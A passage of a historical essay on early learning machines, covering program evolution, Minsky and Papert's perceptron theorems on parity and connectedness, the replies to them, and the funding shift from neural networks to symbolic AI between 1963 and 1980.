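The calculation assumes that a program gets no credit for solving only one of the tasks, and that solving one does not make the other easier. It also assumes there is room for both solutions and that neither interferes with the other. The saving in the 2N case depends on someone knowing how to divide the problem, and on the machine protecting the part it has already solved.

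The million hours are partly due to how bad Friedberg's procedure was. If pure chance needed only a thousandth as many trials, N would be 300, and two tasks together would take 90,000 trials, or one hour. But three such tasks would take 27 million trials, and four would take 8.1 billion, or about ten years. This is a limit of scale, since each added task multiplies the number of trials.

Campaigne hoped to get the sum instead of the product by breeding programs, with each new trial taking some lines from one successful program and some from another. In 1967 Barricelli, who had evolved numbers in Princeton in the 1950s, Jon Reed and Robert Toombs tested crossing on strategies for a simplified form of poker. They found it most useful when each inherited element had a separate effect. The effect of a line of code, however, depends heavily on the other lines, so Campaigne's other suggestion,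 to build programs out of whole subroutines, seems more promising.

### Minsky on hill-climbing

Minsky set these failures within a general account of search. Hill-climbing is like trying to get the highest reading on the meter of a sealed box with many dials. The searcher turns each dial slightly to see how the reading changes, moves all the dials a little in the directions that raise it, and repeats. Finding the best direction takes roughly 100 small tests with 100 dials and roughly 200 with 200, while the number of possible settings multiplies with every dial added. Minsky thought the slow growth in the number of tests was the method's great virtue.

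The well-known weakness of hill climbing is the false peak, a setting that is better than all its neighbours but far from the best. Minsky doubted that this was the main obstacle. He thought the usual trouble on really hard problems was finding any significant peak at all, because a small change tends to make either no difference or a large one, as in the training of hidden layers. He called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest. Small steps on a mesa reveal nothing about where to go, and steps long enough to reach another mesa are so long that the direction of the last improvement no longer helps in choosing the next one.

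The searcher can avoid this problem by redefining which attempts count as neighbours. Replacing one complete sorting routine with another changes many instructions but may alter the program's behaviour only slightly, whereas changing a single instruction inside the routine may ruin it. This approach requires that the routines already exist.

Minsky also traced Friedberg's failure to the credit assignment problem. If winning a game of chess involves a million decisions, a trainer could give each one a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this worked only where the decisions contribute more or less independently, and that machines that learned this way were weak problem-solvers. Newell had argued that the result of a game, "win, lose or draw", probably contains too little information for a chess program to learn anything in a reasonable time, so the program must also set itself smaller goals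 and learn from those.

One way to get more information out of a game is to learn something at every move, as Arthur Samuel's program for checkers (draughts) could. The program estimated the value of a position directly, then looked several moves ahead and estimated it again. It used the difference between the two estimates to adjust the weights in its formula. Minsky called it the outstanding game-playing program of its time and judged that it matched average human ability. For learning in general, he recommended a graded series of problems in which each solution provides parts for the next. He thought the alternatives were to give the machine advanced abilities at the start, or to explore on a scale found perhaps only in the evolution of life.

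This analysis fits programs better than networks. Minsky assumed that the searcher has no formula for what happens inside the box and so cannot use calculus. This is true of Friedberg's programs, because there is nothing halfway between a "load" and a "jump". Networks of threshold units have mesas too, but a designer can replace a threshold of 1.5 with a smooth curve, such as 1/(1 + e^(1.5 − s)), where s is the sum. Raising the sum from 1.1 to 1.2 then raises the output from 0.40 to 0.43, and the designer can use calculus to work out how this affects the error later in the network. Widrow and Hoff had already gained a similar advantage for a single unit by measuring its error before the threshold.

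When the result is a graded error, smooth units provide a direction to move in, which Friedberg's machine lacked. False peaks remain possible, though, and a unit with a very large sum hardly responds to small changes because the curve is nearly flat far from its middle. If the only feedback is that the machine lost a game, a smooth network still has no way to identify which move was the mistake.

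### Bremermann's points of stagnation

Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, tried evolution on problems with well-understood solutions so that he could see exactly where it failed. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), he described a "point of stagnation", where no change to a single variable improves the result. His smallest example has two switches. The score is 1/2 with both off, 0 with only one on, and 1 with both on. Evolution that starts with both off and changes one switch at a time never reaches the best setting.

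The number of combinations to try grows quickly when several switches can change at once. With 100 switches, there are 4,950 pairs and more than 17 trillion sets of ten. If each switch has a 1 in 100 chance of changing in each trial, any particular pair will change together about once in 10,000 trials.

In his first experiments, Bremermann and his programmer, S. Salaff, tried to solve systems of linear equations. The program made a guess, measured how far each equation was from being satisfied, and kept changes that reduced the total error. With up to about ten variables and favourable equations, it came close to the solution in a few minutes of computer time, but it got stuck when the equations were unfavourable.

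The equations 10x − 10y = 0 and x + y = 2, whose solution is x = 1, y = 1, show how this happens. The score to reduce is the sum of the squared errors, which is 4 at x = 0, y = 0. Raising either x or y alone by 0.1 increases the score to 4.61, and lowering either by the same amount increases it further. Raising both together by 0.1 reduces it to 3.24. A smaller step of 0.01 in x alone reduces the score to 3.97, but progress is then very slow. Bremermann likewise found that smaller steps freed his program for a while, but it then got trapped again.

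He conjectured that sexual reproduction exists in nature to free populations stuck at such points. To test this, he combined solutions that had stagnated at different points, in pairs and in larger groups, both by averaging and by random mixing. None of this helped much with linear equations. Averaging worked better for linear programming, where the aim is to minimise a quantity while keeping within a set of limits. Solutions tended to get stuck against different limits, and because the average of two permitted solutions is always permitted, averaging could move them away from those limits and let them improve again. The method worked in seconds with four variables or fewer, but with eight the whole population drifted against one of the limits and stayed there.

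Bremermann also argued that faster computers would not make blind search practical. From quantum theory he derived a rough upper bound on processing speed of 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of a computer. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could then process about 10^93 bits, and a problem with little more than 300 yes-or-no choices has more combinations than that. This is a good argument against trying every possibility, but it does little to explain why his own method stalled at eight variables. It stalled because it lacked a useful direction in which to search, and the established methods for linear programming had no difficulty with such problems.

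Other researchers encountered fewer mesas because they varied quantities that change smoothly. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, traces evolution strategies to work by Ingo Rechenberg in 1964 and Hans-Paul Schwefel in 1965. These methods make small random changes to a list of numbers, such as the dimensions of a design, where a slight change usually has a slight effect.

### Fogel's finite-state machines

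Lawrence Fogel, an engineer at the aerospace company General Dynamics, wanted to evolve intelligence. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Dr. Lawrence J. Fogel* dates his research programme to 1961, and in 1966 he published the book *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* with Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh. They considered prediction central to intelligent behaviour, so they evolved machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence.

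These were finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states and a table. For each state and each incoming symbol, the table gives an output and the next state. For example, a machine with two states can predict the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 by switching state at every step and giving a different output in each state.

Fogel's program copied each machine and made a random change to the copy, altering an output, a next state or the starting state, or adding or deleting a state. It scored parents and offspring on how well they would have predicted the sequence so far, and kept the better ones. After the best machine predicted the next symbol, the program added the actual symbol to the sequence and repeated the process.

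In one experiment the sequence recorded whether each whole number, starting from 1, was prime. After 719 numbers the best machine had a single state and predicted "not prime" every time. It was right about 82 per cent of the time, because only 128 of those numbers are prime. This was a sensible result under the experimenters' scoring, which deducted 0.01 for every state a machine had. A six-state machine that predicted "prime" for every number not divisible by 2 or 3 would have been right about 84 per cent of the time, too small a gain to offset the 0.05 deduction for its five extra states.

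Fogel and his colleagues then set a higher payoff for correctly predicting rare events. The machines that evolved under the new rule eventually classified numbers divisible by 2 or 3 as not prime. Nobody had programmed division into them, so this was a real, if modest, discovery by evolution.

Prediction suited evolution better than Friedberg's tasks did. The score was a percentage rather than simply right or wrong, and changing one entry in the table often affected only some of the predictions, so a machine could improve a little at a time. But a finite-state machine that predicted every symbol correctly would eventually repeat itself. The primes never settle into a repeating pattern, so no such machine can predict them all, however long it evolves.

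According to the American Society for Cybernetics, Fogel applied the method in industry, medicine and defence from 1965 until 2007. These applications are fair evidence that it was useful, but they do little to resolve doubts about the book's title, since a method can be good at improving designs without leading to general intelligence.

### Knowledge and self-improvement

In *The Heuristics of Nature* (1980), the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat blamed the poor results of early program evolution on its reliance on random changes, which are nearly always harmful to a program. He thought the process needed knowledge of which changes were plausible, and speculated that DNA had evolved to encode such knowledge.

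Much of the earlier evidence supports him. Friedberg's machine did better when it started with a few useful instructions, and better again when people divided the problem for it. Bremermann had also called for heuristics, by which he meant any guidance that eliminates unpromising possibilities. But the guidance has to be right. Friedberg's success numbers were a form of guidance, and Campaigne's experiments went far worse with them than with no guidance. Even correct guidance can leave the programmer with most of the credit because, as Campaigne had noticed at the outset, enough limits on what the computer may write make the result a foregone conclusion.

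Minsky criticized Friedberg's work but expected a great deal from programs that could improve themselves. He wrote in "Artificial Intelligence", an article in the September 1966 *Scientific American*, that real self-improvement would start a rapid evolutionary process. As a machine improved both itself and its model of itself, he added, people would begin to see what they call consciousness, intuition and intelligence. He gave no date, writing that it was hard to say how close this threshold was, but that the world would not be the same once machines had crossed it. He had been similarly careful in 1961, when he wrote that an era of intelligent problem-solving machines was about to begin but declined to guess what it would bring.

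The process he described in 1966 required a machine with a model of its own workings, which it could use to choose its changes. Friedberg's machine had no such model, and its rule for making and scoring changes stayed the same however many programs it tried. The poker experiment of 1967 went slightly further, because the strategies inherited some of the settings that controlled their own variation, so those settings could evolve too.

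## What Minsky and Papert proved in 1969

In 1961 Minsky argued, without proving it, that random features would probably never show whether a figure is in one piece. He and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who joined him at MIT, then looked for results that would hold no matter how cleverly someone chose the features. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), they wrote that a perceptron can learn any classification it can represent, but that they had found nothing in the large literature about which classifications those are. This was slightly unfair to Rosenblatt, who had proved that the number of features limits what a perceptron can represent, but he had no theorems about particular geometrical properties. Minsky and Papert expanded the work into a book in 1969.

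### The machine and the order of a predicate

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) analysed Rosenblatt's perceptron with one adjustable layer, in which a single trained threshold unit combines the outputs of fixed features. Each feature takes some points of the picture as input and outputs 1 or 0. Rosenblatt's features were threshold units, but Minsky and Papert allowed features to compute any function of their input points.

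Minsky and Papert studied two ways of keeping features local, because without some restriction a single feature could compute the right answer, leaving nothing to prove. In the first, all the points a feature depends on must lie within a circle much smaller than the picture. In the second, the points may lie anywhere, but their number is limited.

The second restriction leads to the book's central definition, the order of a predicate. A predicate is a yes-or-no question about a picture. Its order is the smallest number k for which some perceptron can answer it using only features that each depend on at most k points. The definition allows any number of features and weights of any size, so a perceptron whose features each depend on fewer than k points cannot answer a predicate of order k, however many features it has and however they are weighted.

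The question "Are more than 50 points on?" has order 1, since the perceptron can give every point a weight of 1 and set the threshold at 50. Testing whether a solid figure is convex has order at most 3, because a figure that isn't convex has two points whose midpoint lies outside it, and each feature can check one pair of points and their midpoint. Recognising the outline of a circle has order 4, because three points determine a circle and the feature can check whether a fourth point on it is missing.

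A low-order predicate can still be impractical to compute. Testing for convexity on the Mark I's 400-point retina means checking about 80,000 pairs of points, but the machine had only 512 association units. Minsky and Papert also warned that many of the low-order solutions were tricks that would fail if the definition of the pattern changed slightly.

### Parity

Parity asks whether an odd number of inputs are on. With three inputs, each equal to 1 or 0, a perceptron can compute it from the sum

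x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃

and a threshold of 0.5. Each product is a feature that outputs 1 only if all its inputs are on.

| Inputs on | From single inputs | From pairs | From the triple | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 4 | 1 |

Could other weights do without the triple, the only feature that sees all three inputs? Minsky and Papert's proof that they could not begins with symmetry. Parity depends on how many inputs are on and not on which ones. If some set of weights works, it still works after someone swaps the inputs around, and so does the average over all the possible swaps. In the averaged version every single input has the same weight, a, and every pair has the same weight, b. (Products are the only features the proof has to consider, because any other feature is a combination of them.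 "A but not B", for example, is x₁ − x₁x₂.)

Let T₀, T₁, T₂ and T₃ be the sums with none, one, two and three inputs on. Without the triple, they are 0, a, 2a + b and 3a + 3b, so T₃ + 3T₁ always equals 3T₂ + T₀. But parity requires T₁ and T₃ to be above the threshold, and T₀ and T₂ not to be. T₃ + 3T₁ would then be more than four times the threshold and 3T₂ + T₀ at most that, so they could not be equal. Parity on three inputs therefore has order 3.

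The same equation shows how large the weights must be. The triple adds its weight only to T₃, so that weight must equal T₃ + 3T₁ − 3T₂ − T₀. For every odd sum to exceed every even sum by at least 1, the triple's weight must be at least 4, which is the value in the formula.

With n inputs, the averaged sum is a polynomial in the number of inputs that are on. Its degree is at most the largest number of inputs that any one feature depends on. The polynomial must cross the threshold n times as the number of inputs that are on rises from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross a threshold at most k times, so at least one feature must depend on all n inputs.

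To tell whether an even number of inputs are on, a perceptron whose features are all products of inputs needs every possible product, and its largest weight doubles with each added input. With 20 inputs, it needs more than a million features and a weight of at least 524,288. Minsky and Papert pointed out that the weights would take up more memory than a list of all the patterns with an even number on, so it is hard to say that such a machine has grasped what the patterns have in common. They added that with more than about 20 points, no simple analogue device could store the full range of weights some predicates require. The Mark I used analogue devices, potentiometers, to store its weights.

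Learning would also take impractically long. The feature that depends on all 20 inputs is active only when every input is on. If its weight starts at zero and each correction changes it by 1, the machine must make at least 524,288 mistakes on that pattern. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem still guarantees that training will eventually succeed. Minsky and Papert replied that trying every setting in turn would eventually succeed too, so the useful comparison is between the speed of learning and the speed of blind search. Scale is the limit for parity on a perceptron made of products, because suitable weights exist but the training rule can find them in practice only for a small number of inputs.

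### Connectedness

Connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, matters much more for machine vision than parity does, because a machine that cannot detect it will have trouble separating one object from another.

For features confined to small circles, the proof needs only four pictures. Each shows three long horizontal lines, one above another. At each end, a short link joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line. If both links go to the top, the bottom line is separate, and if both go to the bottom, the top line is separate. If one goes to the top and the other to the bottom, all three lines are connected.

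When both links are at the top, the figure is in two pieces, so the sum should not exceed the threshold. Moving only the left link down connects the figure, so it must raise the sum above the threshold. Moving only the right link down must do the same. No feature is large enough to cover both ends, so moving both links changes the sum by the two amounts added together, which raises it even higher. The perceptron therefore classifies the figure as connected, even though it is again in two pieces.

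A feature that may depend on widely separated points can include both ends at once, so the second restriction requires a different proof. Take seven rows of four squares and fill the first, third, fifth and seventh. The figure is connected if each of the three gap rows contains at least one filled square. Suppose the gap rows contain 4, 1 and 1 filled squares in one picture, and 3, 3 and 0 in another. Only the first figure is connected, but both have six filled squares in the gap rows, which form six pairs in the same row and nine pairs in different rows. Shuffling the squares within a gap row or exchanging the contents of the gap rows never changes whether the figure is connected, so the perceptron's weights can be averaged as before. The output of an order-2 perceptron then depends only on these three counts, so it must be the same for both pictures.

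To rule out higher orders, Minsky and Papert used more gaps and wider rows, with (t − 1)² squares in the first gap, (t − 3)² in the second, (t − 5)² in the third and so on. The figure is disconnected when t is odd, because one gap is then empty, but no gap is empty when t is even. With m gaps, the sum must therefore cross the threshold 2m times as t goes from 0 to 2m. If each feature depends on at most k points, the sum is a polynomial in t of degree at most 2k, because the number of squares in each gap is quadratic in t. So k must be at least m, and since m can grow with the picture, no fixed order is enough.

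This argument shows that the order grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points. Minsky and Papert soon improved this bound. Mycielski (1972), a review of the book by the mathematician Jan Mycielski in *Book Reviews*, gives the order for an n by n picture as at least some constant times n, and reports that nobody yet knew whether it grew as fast as n². According to the book, a 100 by 100 picture whose opposite edges join up requires many hundreds of points per feature. A feature that large is hardly local, and there are so many possible ones that a random sample is unlikely to contain the right set.

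Holes make the problem hard. Minsky and Papert explained in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972) that if a figure has no holes, a machine can count its pieces by adding up how much the boundary turns in each small region, because the total is 360 degrees per piece. Each hole subtracts 360 degrees, so two separate pieces, one with a hole, give the same total as one solid piece. Mycielski describes a theorem in the book, by Michael Paterson, that shows the limit of local evidence. If a perceptron of limited order gives the same answer however a figure is stretched or bent, the answer can depend only on the number of pieces minus the number of holes.

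### Combining two easy predicates

Suppose a picture has three regions of equal size, and a, b and c are the numbers of points turned on in the first, second and third. The question "Is a greater than c?" has order 1, because the perceptron can give each point in the first region a weight of +1 and each point in the third a weight of −1. "Is b greater than c?" also has order 1. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of the question "Are both true?" increases without limit as the regions grow.

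Averaging again turns the sum into a polynomial, this time in a, b and c. If one order were enough for regions of every size, some polynomial in u = a − c and v = b − c, not zero everywhere, would have to be never negative when u and v are both positive and never positive otherwise. When v is held at some positive value, the polynomial goes from negative to positive as u goes from far below zero to far above it, so the highest power of u must be odd. When v is held at a negative value, the polynomial must be negative at both extremes of u, so the same highest power must be even. No polynomial can meet both conditions.

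This theorem describes more exactly a problem Rosenblatt had reported, that a perceptron able to recognise several shapes makes mistakes when they appear together. The book also has a related result about context. A perceptron of order 2 can recognise a picture consisting only of a horizontal line from one side to the other, but no perceptron of limited order can tell whether a picture contains such a line among other things.

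### A program that remembers two positions

A computer that looks at one point at a time can settle parity by remembering a single bit, which it reverses at every point that is on. Minsky and Papert gave a program for connectedness that is almost as economical:

1. Scan the picture point by point until the first point of the figure.
2. Continue the scan. Whenever it passes from a point outside the figure to one inside, pause and follow the boundary from there.
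3. If the boundary leads to a point that comes earlier in the scan, this piece is not a new one, and the scan resumes.
4. If the boundary leads back to where it started without meeting an earlier point, the piece is separate from the rest and the figure is disconnected.
5. If the scan reaches the end of the picture, the figure is connected.

The program has to remember only where the scan has paused and where it is on the boundary. In a 100 by 100 picture that takes 28 bits, and the program never examines a point more than three times. (It assumes that the figure has simple boundaries and does not touch the edge of the picture.)

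Minsky and Papert concluded that connectedness is inherently serial, because where to look next depends on what one has just found. A perceptron collects all its evidence at once and can only add it up. Comparing it with a serial program is slightly unfair, since a programmer gave the program its method for testing connectedness, while a perceptron was supposed to learn the distinction from examples. But the program shows that the difficulty lies in how the perceptron combines evidence, not in the problem itself.

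Minsky and Papert thought that adjusting weights worked well when somebody had chosen the features to suit the task, as Samuel had for his checkers program, so they did not oppose learning machines in general. But they thought that to learn anything substantial quickly, a machine needed a good deal of structure to start with.

### The exclusive-or legend

Many short accounts reduce the book to exclusive-or. A typical example, Lehigh University's library exhibition note *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, presents that function as one of the main problems Minsky and Papert identified. Hawkins had already raised it in 1961. In their 1967 paper, Minsky and Papert used the two-input case as an introductory example of the averaging method and called it "simple, almost trivial". Exclusive-or is parity on two inputs and has order 2, so a perceptron as the book defines it can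 easily compute the function with one feature that depends on both inputs. A threshold unit can't compute it only when it receives the inputs directly, with no features in between.

Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks could compute exclusive-or, contrary to a stronger version of the legend. They had published a layered network for parity on any number of inputs. It is an example of what they called a Gamba machine, after the Italian physicist Augusto Gamba, in which the features are themselves threshold units that may take input from the whole picture. For three inputs, one hidden unit fires if at least one input is on, another if at least two are, and a third if all three are. The output unit gives them weights of +1, −1 and +1, so its sum is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on and 0 when an even number are. For 20 inputs, this network needs 20 hidden units, while the perceptron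 made of products needs over a million features. In the same paper, they also solved the problem of the three regions with two hidden units and an "and".

### The judgement on many layers

These successes did not change their minds about layered machines. In 1967 they were "quite certain" that a machine with two layers of threshold units would still be unable to recognize deeper geometric properties. They conjectured that to decide connectedness, such a machine would need almost as many hidden units as there are possible closed curves on the grid. They could not prove this because the idea of order is no help when every hidden unit may depend on every point, and they could not find a way to average the weights inside the hidden layer. They admitted that they did not understand these machines very well.

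At the end of the book's discussion of multilayer perceptrons, Minsky and Papert listed the perceptron's attractions, including its linearity and its learning theorem, and saw no reason to expect them in a version with many layers. In the sentence that later critics quote most, they gave their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", but also said that research should either explain this judgment or overturn it. They added that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem for layered machines, or a deep reason why there is none. The quotation site Quotewise reproduces more of the passage.

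O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, called this judgment the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology, but quoted only the end of the sentence and left out the invitation to reject it. The forecast was badly wrong, but part of the reasoning behind it has held up, since the training method that researchers adopted in the 1980s has no general guarantee like Rosenblatt's. Minsky and Papert were wrong to suppose that researchers would find little of interest without such a theorem.

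At the time, at least one mathematician, Mycielski, admired Minsky and Papert's proofs but disagreed with their outlook. He noted their distrust of any single principle or simple machine that was supposed to do everything, and replied that nobody had discovered a law, like those of thermodynamics, that would prevent a large mechanism with a simple description from being as intelligent as a person.

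### Block's reply

H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, reviewed *Perceptrons* in 1970. *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017), a blog post with notes from a talk, quotes his main complaint that Minsky and Papert had studied "a severely limited class of machines from a viewpoint quite alien to Rosenblatt's", so the title would mislead readers who wanted to learn about perceptrons in general. Rosenblatt's own book included perceptrons with more layers and with feedback. Block compared Minsky and Papert to a man who performs a circumcision, throws the baby into the furnace and hands the father the foreskin, saying it will never amount to much. He also praised their "mathematical virtuosity".

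Block was right that the name "perceptron" covered more machines than the book considers, and theorists had already studied some of the others. Block, Bruce Knight and Rosenblatt published an analysis of a four-layer perceptron in 1962, and in *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons*, Kesten (1963) examined how it would settle down when shown a random sequence of pictures. The book's theorems on order do not apply to networks whose hidden units can each take input from the whole picture, or to networks with loops. Papert (1988) conceded that readers had taken the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when he and Minsky had demonstrated "something much less".

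Despite this reply, the limits still applied to the machines that people had built and trained. The Mark I and Minos each had one layer of adjustable weights, and random perceptrons of Rosenblatt's kind are one of the families the book defines. If no association unit takes input from more than ten points, the perceptron has an order of at most 10. It cannot compute parity on 11 inputs, and on a large enough retina it cannot tell whether a figure is connected, however many units it has and however long it trains. Block could point to richer designs, but nobody had an efficient way to train them.

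In a filmed interview much later, Minsky complained that colleagues had believed a false rumour about the book without looking at the original problem, and that the limits of networks with many layers and no loops were still there. His claim had some basis for networks of fixed depth in which each unit takes input from only a few others. If every unit takes input from ten units in the layer before, a unit in the first layer depends on ten points of the picture, one in the second on at most 100 and one in the third on at most 1,000, so the order is still limited. But the limit rises tenfold with each layer. In a 100 by 100 picture, a unit in the fourth layer can depend on all 10,000 points, so order alone no longer rules anything out. The theorems of 1969 did not address how many units such a network would need or whether any procedure could train it.

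## Why most researchers gave up neural networks, 1963 to 1980

Two of the three main American groups had already left neural network research by 1969, although popular accounts often say that Minsky and Papert's book ended the field that year.

### Stanford and SRI change direction

Widrow's group at Stanford stopped working on neural networks in about 1965 or 1966, mainly because it could not train more than one layer, Widrow told Olazaran. Meanwhile, the learning rule he and Hoff had devised for a single unit was proving useful in adaptive antennas, where a circuit multiplies the signals from several aerials by adjustable weights and adds them up. The rule changes the weights to reduce the error in the total, which makes the antenna less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal. The circuit is an Adaline without its threshold. Because it has no threshold and no hidden layer, small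 changes that reduce the squared error lead towards the best weights without getting stuck at a worse setting.

At Bell Laboratories, R. W. Lucky's team used adaptive filters to correct distortion on telephone lines. According to Widrow, this let a line carry four times as much data. Widrow linked his own change of direction to Hoff's departure for Intel, which he dated to 1965 or 1966. Intel was founded in 1968, so his dates were not exact, but Widrow's group published its work on adaptive antennas in 1967.

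In November 1963, SRI's Charles Rosen wrote a memo proposing a mobile machine that would combine neural networks with symbolic programs. His group was also impressed by a program that Larry Roberts had written at MIT that year, which turned pictures of blocks into line drawings and compared these with stored descriptions of solid shapes. By about 1965 the money for Minos was running out, and the group still had no way to train its second layer. Nilsson recalled thinking that they had gone about as far as they could.

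The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, who taught them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. They then built a mobile robot called Shakey, which could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects. The project ran from 1966 to 1972 (Nilsson 1984, *Shakey The Robot*). NASA and the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) sponsored it (Rosen 1970, *An Experimental Mobile Automaton*). Rosen recalled that it took up to two years to sell the idea to ARPA, partly because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background. Nilsson (1984), in *The SRI Artificial Intelligence Center*, traces what became a major centre of AI research to Rosen's early interest in learning machines.

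Minsky and Papert's arguments may have contributed to these departures, though their book cannot have caused them. They began their joint study in about 1963, and the researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that its main points were well known by the mid-1960s. Minsky had also consulted for SRI and knew Minos well. Rosen remembered that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Some of the hostility predated the joint study. Nilsson recalled that when he applied to SRI in 1961, a researcher there warned him that neural networks were "premature" and could damage his reputation (quoted in Liu, 2024, *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*).

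### Rosenblatt's last years

Rosenblatt kept working on neural networks. At Cornell University he built Tobermory, a perceptron for recognising speech, named after a talking cat in a story by Saki. According to Liu, he worked on it from 1961 to 1967, and it had four layers and 12,000 weights made from magnetic cores. Richard O'Brien, who headed Cornell's biology division, recalled a more ambitious plan in which Tobermory would see a mouse run across the room, hear it squeak and say aloud that it must be a mouse.

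Rosenblatt also tested whether memories could pass from one rat to another and worked on a way to detect planets around other stars. He died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday. McCulloch and Pitts had both died in 1969.

### The funding record

Rosenblatt's main funder was the US Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, told Olazaran that the office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. Technology's Stories describes ARPA as the primary funder of AI research during the field's first two booms, and the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) calls its role pivotal. ARPA supported symbolic AI at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt never attracted money on ARPA's scale because he wasn't offering a large practical benefit. Rosenblatt also lacked a security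 clearance. Marshall Yovits, who had handled his funding in the early years, attributed this to involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War.

O'Brien gave a much higher figure in a tribute after Rosenblatt's death, saying that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year only a few years earlier, and that the money then "melted like summer snow". The two figures may be compatible, since Denicoff was describing what one office could give, while O'Brien spoke of several agencies and may have included the work on rats. But both men were speaking from memory and neither listed the grants, so the amount Rosenblatt received is uncertain.

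O'Brien blamed the Mansfield amendment to the defence budget for 1970, which required military research to have direct relevance to a military need. The amendment came at the end of a longer change. American science funding had grown very quickly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, but growth slowed from about 1965 and agencies began to ask for practical results. The amendment came too late to explain why Widrow and the SRI group left, and Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had been failing to attract more money well before the 1969 book. Neural networks also lost much more than symbolic AI, which the general squeeze on funding does not explain. ARPA's preference for symbolic AI is the better explanation.

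It is less clear what more money would have achieved. Yovits thought a large machine would have been pointless. Denicoff believed that any research programme makes most of its progress in its first few years. Both had reason to defend their office's decisions, but a bigger perceptron with one trained layer would still have had the limits that Minsky and Papert proved.

### Olazaran's account of closure

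Olazaran explains the end of the dispute with an idea from the sociology of science. On this view, scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, so evidence alone never ends a controversy. It ends when one side gathers support that the other can't match, including money, machines, institutions and published work. Sociologists call this closure. Afterwards the winning interpretation seems obvious, and new researchers build on it without learning that anyone disputed it.

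In Olazaran's account, the 1969 book finally turned researchers away from neural networks. Most took its theorems about one adjustable layer as evidence against neural networks of every kind. Even for one layer, the theorems could be interpreted in more than one way. Block pointed out that people cannot see whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, or tell at a glance which of the two tangled figures on the book's cover is connected. A good model of human perception should therefore fail at these tasks too. His argument works well for parity but less well for connectedness, since people easily see that two separate blobs are separate.

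By 1969 few people were in a position to press such objections. Widrow considered the theorems irrelevant to the more complicated machines he had worked on, but he was busy with antennas. The SRI group had moved to symbolic AI, and Rosenblatt was isolated. The symbolic researchers also had the best access to digital computers, which suited their programs and were improving rapidly. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) attributes the common reading of the book to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own authority and control over resources. Olazaran adds that the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s showed that the evidence had been open to another interpretation.

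Several participants denied that a fight over money decided the matter. Minsky called the story about ARPA (later renamed DARPA) "just a myth" and said the real problem was a lack of good ideas. Papert mocked the story in his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* (available at The Daily Papert) by retelling it as a fairy tale in which two sister sciences compete for the favour of "Lord DARPA". But he admitted the same year that he and Minsky had been driven partly by the belief that neural network research was wasting money and effort. Michael Arbib, who worked on brain models throughout the period, thought that funding priorities and academic fashion had moved to symbolic AI before *Perceptrons* came out.

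Olazaran's theory goes too far in treating the winning side's technical superiority as purely a result of its victory. By 1965 Rosenblatt, Hawkins and Nilsson had all written that nobody had an efficient way to train several layers, even though they were sympathetic to neural networks. Widrow gave the same reason for leaving. Olazaran's theory fits the 1970s better, when very few people tried to solve the training problem and most assumed that someone had proved it hopeless.

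### Could anyone have trained a deeper network?

Part of the obstacle was that Widrow's units had an abrupt threshold, and backpropagation needs smooth units. Widrow later said that his group would have "given our eye teeth" for backpropagation. Rosenblatt had already discussed units with continuous outputs in his 1962 book, though Liu finds no sign that he considered using calculus to train the hidden layers.

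Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out backpropagation in 1971 or 1972 and looked for a supervisor who would support it. Werbos recalled that Minsky refused because biologists held that a neuron sends only 1s and 0s, and nobody would believe two outsiders who said otherwise. His thesis committee first asked for theorems, then found a simplified version too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He eventually got the degree, but did not publish the method more widely until 1982. If he remembered correctly, backpropagation existed within three years of the 1969 book, but the field failed to recognise it as a good idea. But the reasons he was given had little to do with the book's theorems, and a committee might have reacted the same way without them.

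Minsky told Olazaran that he had not considered the method practical, and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. We can check this using TD-Gammon, an early 1990s program that learned to play backgammon very well using a network with one hidden layer. Training it took about 2 × 10^13 arithmetic operations, by one estimate. The IBM 704 that simulated the first perceptron cost $2 million, according to press reports, and could do at most about 12,000 floating-point additions a second. The CDC 6600, introduced in 1964 and for several years the fastest computer, cost at least $2.4 million. It could do perhaps one million operations a second in ordinary use and about three million at its best. The table spreads each computer's price over five years of continuous use and leaves out staff, power and repairs.

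| Computer | Operations per second | Time for one training run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 12,000 | 53 years | $21 million |
| CDC 6600, ordinary use | 1 million | 231 days | $300,000 |
| CDC 6600, at its best | 3 million | 77 days | $100,000 |

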